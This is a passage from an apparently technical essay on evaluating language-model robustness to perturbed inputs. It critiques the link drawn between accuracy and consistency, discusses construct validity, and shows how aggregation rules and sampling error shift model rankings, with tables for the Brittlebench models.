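The regression mixes easy datasets with hard ones. Average accuracy ranges from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, and we calculate that differences between datasets account for 87% of the variance in accuracy. The close fit therefore shows mostly that models are more consistent on film reviews than on hard science questions. Someone choosing a model for one task needs to know whether the more accurate models on that task are also more consistent, and a pooled regression can fit well even when they are not.

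BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers, provides a clear counterexample. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate, only a point apart. Yet the larger model was more consistent, changing its answer at least once on 22 of the 100 questions, while the smaller one did so on 44. The gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

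Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report this case themselves, along with a similar one on MMLU, and accept that models can differ in inherent robustness. They consider such differences modest beside the overall trend, but the differences are large enough to matter for ranking models. From the published slope and fit, we estimate that a typical result lies 5 to 6 points from the regression line, while the accuracies of all nine models on BoolQ span only 6 points.

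Another difficulty is that accuracy and consistency are linked by definition. A model that answers every version of every question correctly must also give the same answer every time, so consistency has to reach 100% when accuracy does. To show that there is more to it, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how consistent a model would be if each answer were an independent draw:

chance consistency = accuracy²⁴

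This baseline is 48% at 97% accuracy and practically zero below 80%. Actual consistency was higher by an average of 43.4 points on IMDB and 62.9 on BoolQ.

The baseline rules out that consistency is just what luck would produce at a given accuracy, but it assumes that every question is equally hard, which is never true. Suppose a model always gets 88 of 100 questions right and tosses a coin on the other 12. Its accuracy is 94% and its consistency is about 88%, far above the baseline of 23%, only because some questions are easier. Both gpt-oss models also score well above the baseline on BoolQ, yet they differ from each other by 22 points.

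### Whether perturbations are interchangeable noise

The by-product view also holds only if the kind of perturbation matters little. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested this with an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in scores each setting explains. They found no significant effect in 17 of 24 tests (four settings on six datasets), and no setting explained more than about 0.5% of the variance.

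That percentage understates the effect. Each data point is a single right or wrong answer, and most of the variation comes from some questions being harder than others. On RewardBench, the noise setting explained 0.5% of the variance, which we calculate to be a standard deviation of about 3 points in average accuracy across settings. In Brittlebench, whole families of edits lowered several models' accuracy by less than that. The analysis also pools the nine models, so it can't detect an edit that lowers one model's accuracy but not another's.

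Chan and colleagues found that different edits have distinguishable effects on small models' internal representations and on the responses of their attention heads (the components that relate one part of a text to another). This counts against the idea that all edits are the same noise, though the ranking of the edits depended on which measure they used.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is also relevant to the forecast that robustness will improve on its own. It tested 15 models released over 24 months as agents on two benchmarks and found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability. But robustness makes up only a third of its reliability score. The rest covers whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs and whether its stated confidence matches its results, the two areas the paper identifies as most urgent. The slow progress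 in reliability may therefore have little to do with perturbations.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has a similar limit. Agents on CORE-Bench passed 93% of their runs on average but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee every kind of reliability, but this result concerns confidence, not robustness to altered inputs.

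Model size is also a poor substitute for a direct test. In *LANTERN* (2026), which covers multiple-choice questions and instruction-following, larger models were not consistently more robust, and Romanou and colleagues reject the common assumption that scale will remove prompt sensitivity. But larger models aren't always better at a given task, so neither result refutes a claim about competence. The BoolQ comparison is stronger evidence against such a claim because it holds accuracy almost fixed.

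### Testing whether suites measure the same thing

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the quality it is meant to measure. One part of this is convergent validity, which means that the test agrees with other tests of the same quality. Another is discriminant validity, which means that it agrees less closely with tests of other qualities.

For robustness suites, the check requires at least two libraries and two perturbation families. Suppose libraries A and B each generate typos and paraphrases, and the same models are tested on all four sets. Ranking the models by how much their scores drop on each set gives four rankings and six pairwise correlations. If robustness to typos is a distinct property, the two typo rankings should agree with each other more than the typo and paraphrase rankings from the same library do.

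This is a demanding test, because results from one library share questions, scoring software and often a clean run, all of which push their correlation up. If typos and paraphrases from library A still agreed best, the scores would mainly reflect the library. The pattern would also help to decide between the three explanations:

- If robustness is a general trait, all six correlations should be high, even among models with equal clean accuracy.
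- If it is a by-product, the correlations should mostly disappear among equally accurate models, once each ranking has its own clean run.
- If it is a set of separate tolerances, only the two correlations within a family should be high.

The existing evidence covers only parts of this design. In Brittlebench, results for edits from the same family agreed much better than results for edits from different families, as separate tolerances would imply, but all the edits came from one library. Results across tasks are mixed. AgentPerturb's two rankings by relative drop were almost unrelated even though the families were the same, while Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that models ranked similarly on three benchmarks by sensitivity to added nonsense words.

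Benchmark developers seldom run such checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 35.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with others that measure a similar quality, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 61.2% of the articles, the measured quality combined several abilities, and the reviewers recommend measuring each ability separately. They accept that a combined score can be useful if no single measure is adequate.

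A factor analysis of perturbed accuracies would almost certainly find one large general factor, but that factor would probably be competence rather than robustness. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem in results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores, produced a dominant factor that seemed to stand for model size. That factor disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model that lets size influence the hidden abilities and treats each benchmark score as an imperfect measure of them.

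### Robust to what, and by how much

Even a model that failed every test of generality could be robust in a precise sense. According to Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a claim of robustness is incomplete until it names four things: the target that should stay stable, the modifier that changes, the domain of changes allowed, and the tolerance, which is how far the target may move. The target is robust if

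distance between the target before and after the change ≤ tolerance, for every change in the domain

In a text suite, the modifier is the input, and the domain is a set of perturbations at stated severities. The distance is the drop in accuracy if the target is accuracy, or how often the model's answers change if the target is those answers. Two suites with identical perturbations therefore test different claims if one reports accuracy drops and the other reports consistency.

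Whether a model counts as robust depends heavily on the tolerance. When we apply this definition to the worst edit in each Brittlebench family, none of the eight models stays within 5 points of its clean accuracy in all four families. Only Claude Opus 4.5 stays within 7 points, and five models stay within 10. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much lower tolerance for a system that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

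Freiesleben and Grote also reject two ideas similar to the explanations above. They deny that robustness is a loose label for unrelated phenomena, since their definition fits every kind of robustness they consider. They also deny that it reduces to another concept such as generalisation, which is good performance on new data of the same kind as the training data.

But both arguments are about the concept of robustness, so they don't show how models behave. One definition of fluency covers every language, but someone fluent in French may not speak Japanese. Similarly, one definition of robustness can cover typos and padding even if models that tolerate one don't tolerate the other. Competence and robustness could also be distinct concepts and still rise together in practice, as the by-product view holds.

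### What a single score hides

A suite that reports one robustness score has to combine the scores from its families, usually by averaging them. When the families rank models differently, the overall ranking can depend on how each family is weighted. For example, leaving padding out of the Brittlebench average moved Qwen 3 8B from seventh place to third.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) study this problem for benchmarks that combine many tasks. They compare these benchmarks to elections, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They define diversity as how much the model rankings differ across tasks, from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (no agreement). Sensitivity is how much the overall ranking can shift after changes that should not affect it.

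For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the expected order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, which affects the average just as giving the task less weight would. Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of correct and random answers that would change the overall ranking most.

Across the tested benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that could change places. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its pairs could change places, compared with 0.82 and 54% for the OpenLLM Leaderboard. These are worst cases, because some tasks could lose at least 99% of their weight, and few developers would choose such weights. But the trade-off is hard to avoid, since a new family adds information to a suite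 only if it sometimes ranks models differently from the others.

We can place Brittlebench on the same scale by treating its four families as tasks. Ranking the eight models by perturbed accuracy gives a diversity of 0.07, lower than SuperGLUE's. Ranking them by drop in accuracy gives 0.74, close to the 0.75 that four unrelated rankings would average. Only three of the 28 pairs of models keep the same order by drop however the families are weighted, because in those pairs one model lost less than the other in all four families.

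Averaging ranks instead of scores removes the influence of one very large drop, but adding or removing a model can then change the order of two others. The same can happen in HELM, which ranks models by how often each beats the others. By average rank over the four Brittlebench families, Qwen 3 4B is just ahead of Qwen 3 8B. If Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B are removed from the comparison, Qwen 3 8B moves ahead, even though the results for the 4B and 8B models haven't changed.

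Zhang and Hardt adapt economist Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem to benchmarks. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining rankings can do all four of these things: handle every possible set of rankings, rank one model above another if it does better on every task, prevent any one task from determining the result alone, and keep the order of two models independent of the other models. They tested eleven benchmarks that combine ranks, including HELM's robustness results. In more than half of them, adding models could move one of the leading models by at least half the places available.

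### Ways to report robustness

The simplest remedy is to publish a profile with one result per family. Rabanser and colleagues do this for agents, reporting twelve metrics alongside an overall score, and advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their application. A profile shows every family's result, but it often doesn't identify a single best model, and each result is noisier than an average over families. The more results there are, the more likely some model is to look outstanding on one of them by chance. Any mistakes in how the developer grouped the edits also carry over into the profile.

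Someone who does need a single order can weight the families by how often each problem occurs in real use:

expected accuracy = clean accuracy − sum of (share of inputs affected × drop) over all families

This treats each input as having at most one kind of problem. By the same formula, robustness matters little when few inputs are noisy. GPT-5 lost 2.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 to the worst word-level noise in Brittlebench, but if only 10% of a company's inputs were that noisy, the difference would be 0.28 points overall, which a small advantage in clean accuracy would outweigh.

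For this method, the company needs a sample of its own inputs, a way to classify the errors in them, and drops measured at a similar severity. The resulting ranking may be useless to a company with different customers, so a public leaderboard can't use one set of weights for everyone.

A more cautious buyer might judge each model by its worst family. This is close to Freiesleben and Grote's definition, which requires every change in the domain to stay within the tolerance. It suits cases where a single weakness could do serious harm, or where an attacker could look for one. However, one harsh or badly designed family can determine the whole ranking, and adding families can make every model look worse. The largest of several noisy drops is also likely to be an overestimate.

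The table shows how four rules rank the Brittlebench models by their worst drop in each family. The second rule uses illustrative weights of 60% for word-level noise, 20% for added text, and 10% each for padding and paraphrase.

| Model | Equal weights | Mostly word-level noise | Average rank | Worst family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
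| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The top and bottom places are the same under all of these rules, but Llama 3.1 70B could come anywhere from third to sixth. A leaderboard could publish each model's range next to its rank without running any new tests.

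Sampling error needs a separate range. Jo and Wilson use a clustered bootstrap for average accuracy, and the same method can give intervals for ranks. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement, keeping all versions of each question together, and ranks the models on this new sample. The evaluator then repeats the process at least a thousand times. If a model ranks between third and sixth in 95% of the samples, its 95% interval is third to sixth.

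Keeping the versions together is important because they aren't independent evidence. With n questions, K versions of each, an accuracy of p and a correlation of r between answers to versions of the same question,

standard error = √{p(1 − p) × [1 + (K − 1)r] ÷ (nK)}

If a model answers 100 questions in 12 versions each, with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to versions of the same question, the standard error of its accuracy is 2.9 percentage points. Treating the 1,200 answers as independent would give 1.2 points, which would make many ties between models look like real differences.

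Rank intervals require per-question results, which many published tables omit, and they often show that half the models are tied. They also assume the suite's choice of families. More questions would narrow the interval for Llama 3.1 70B under any one weighting rule, but wouldn't determine whether padding should get a quarter of the weight or a tenth.
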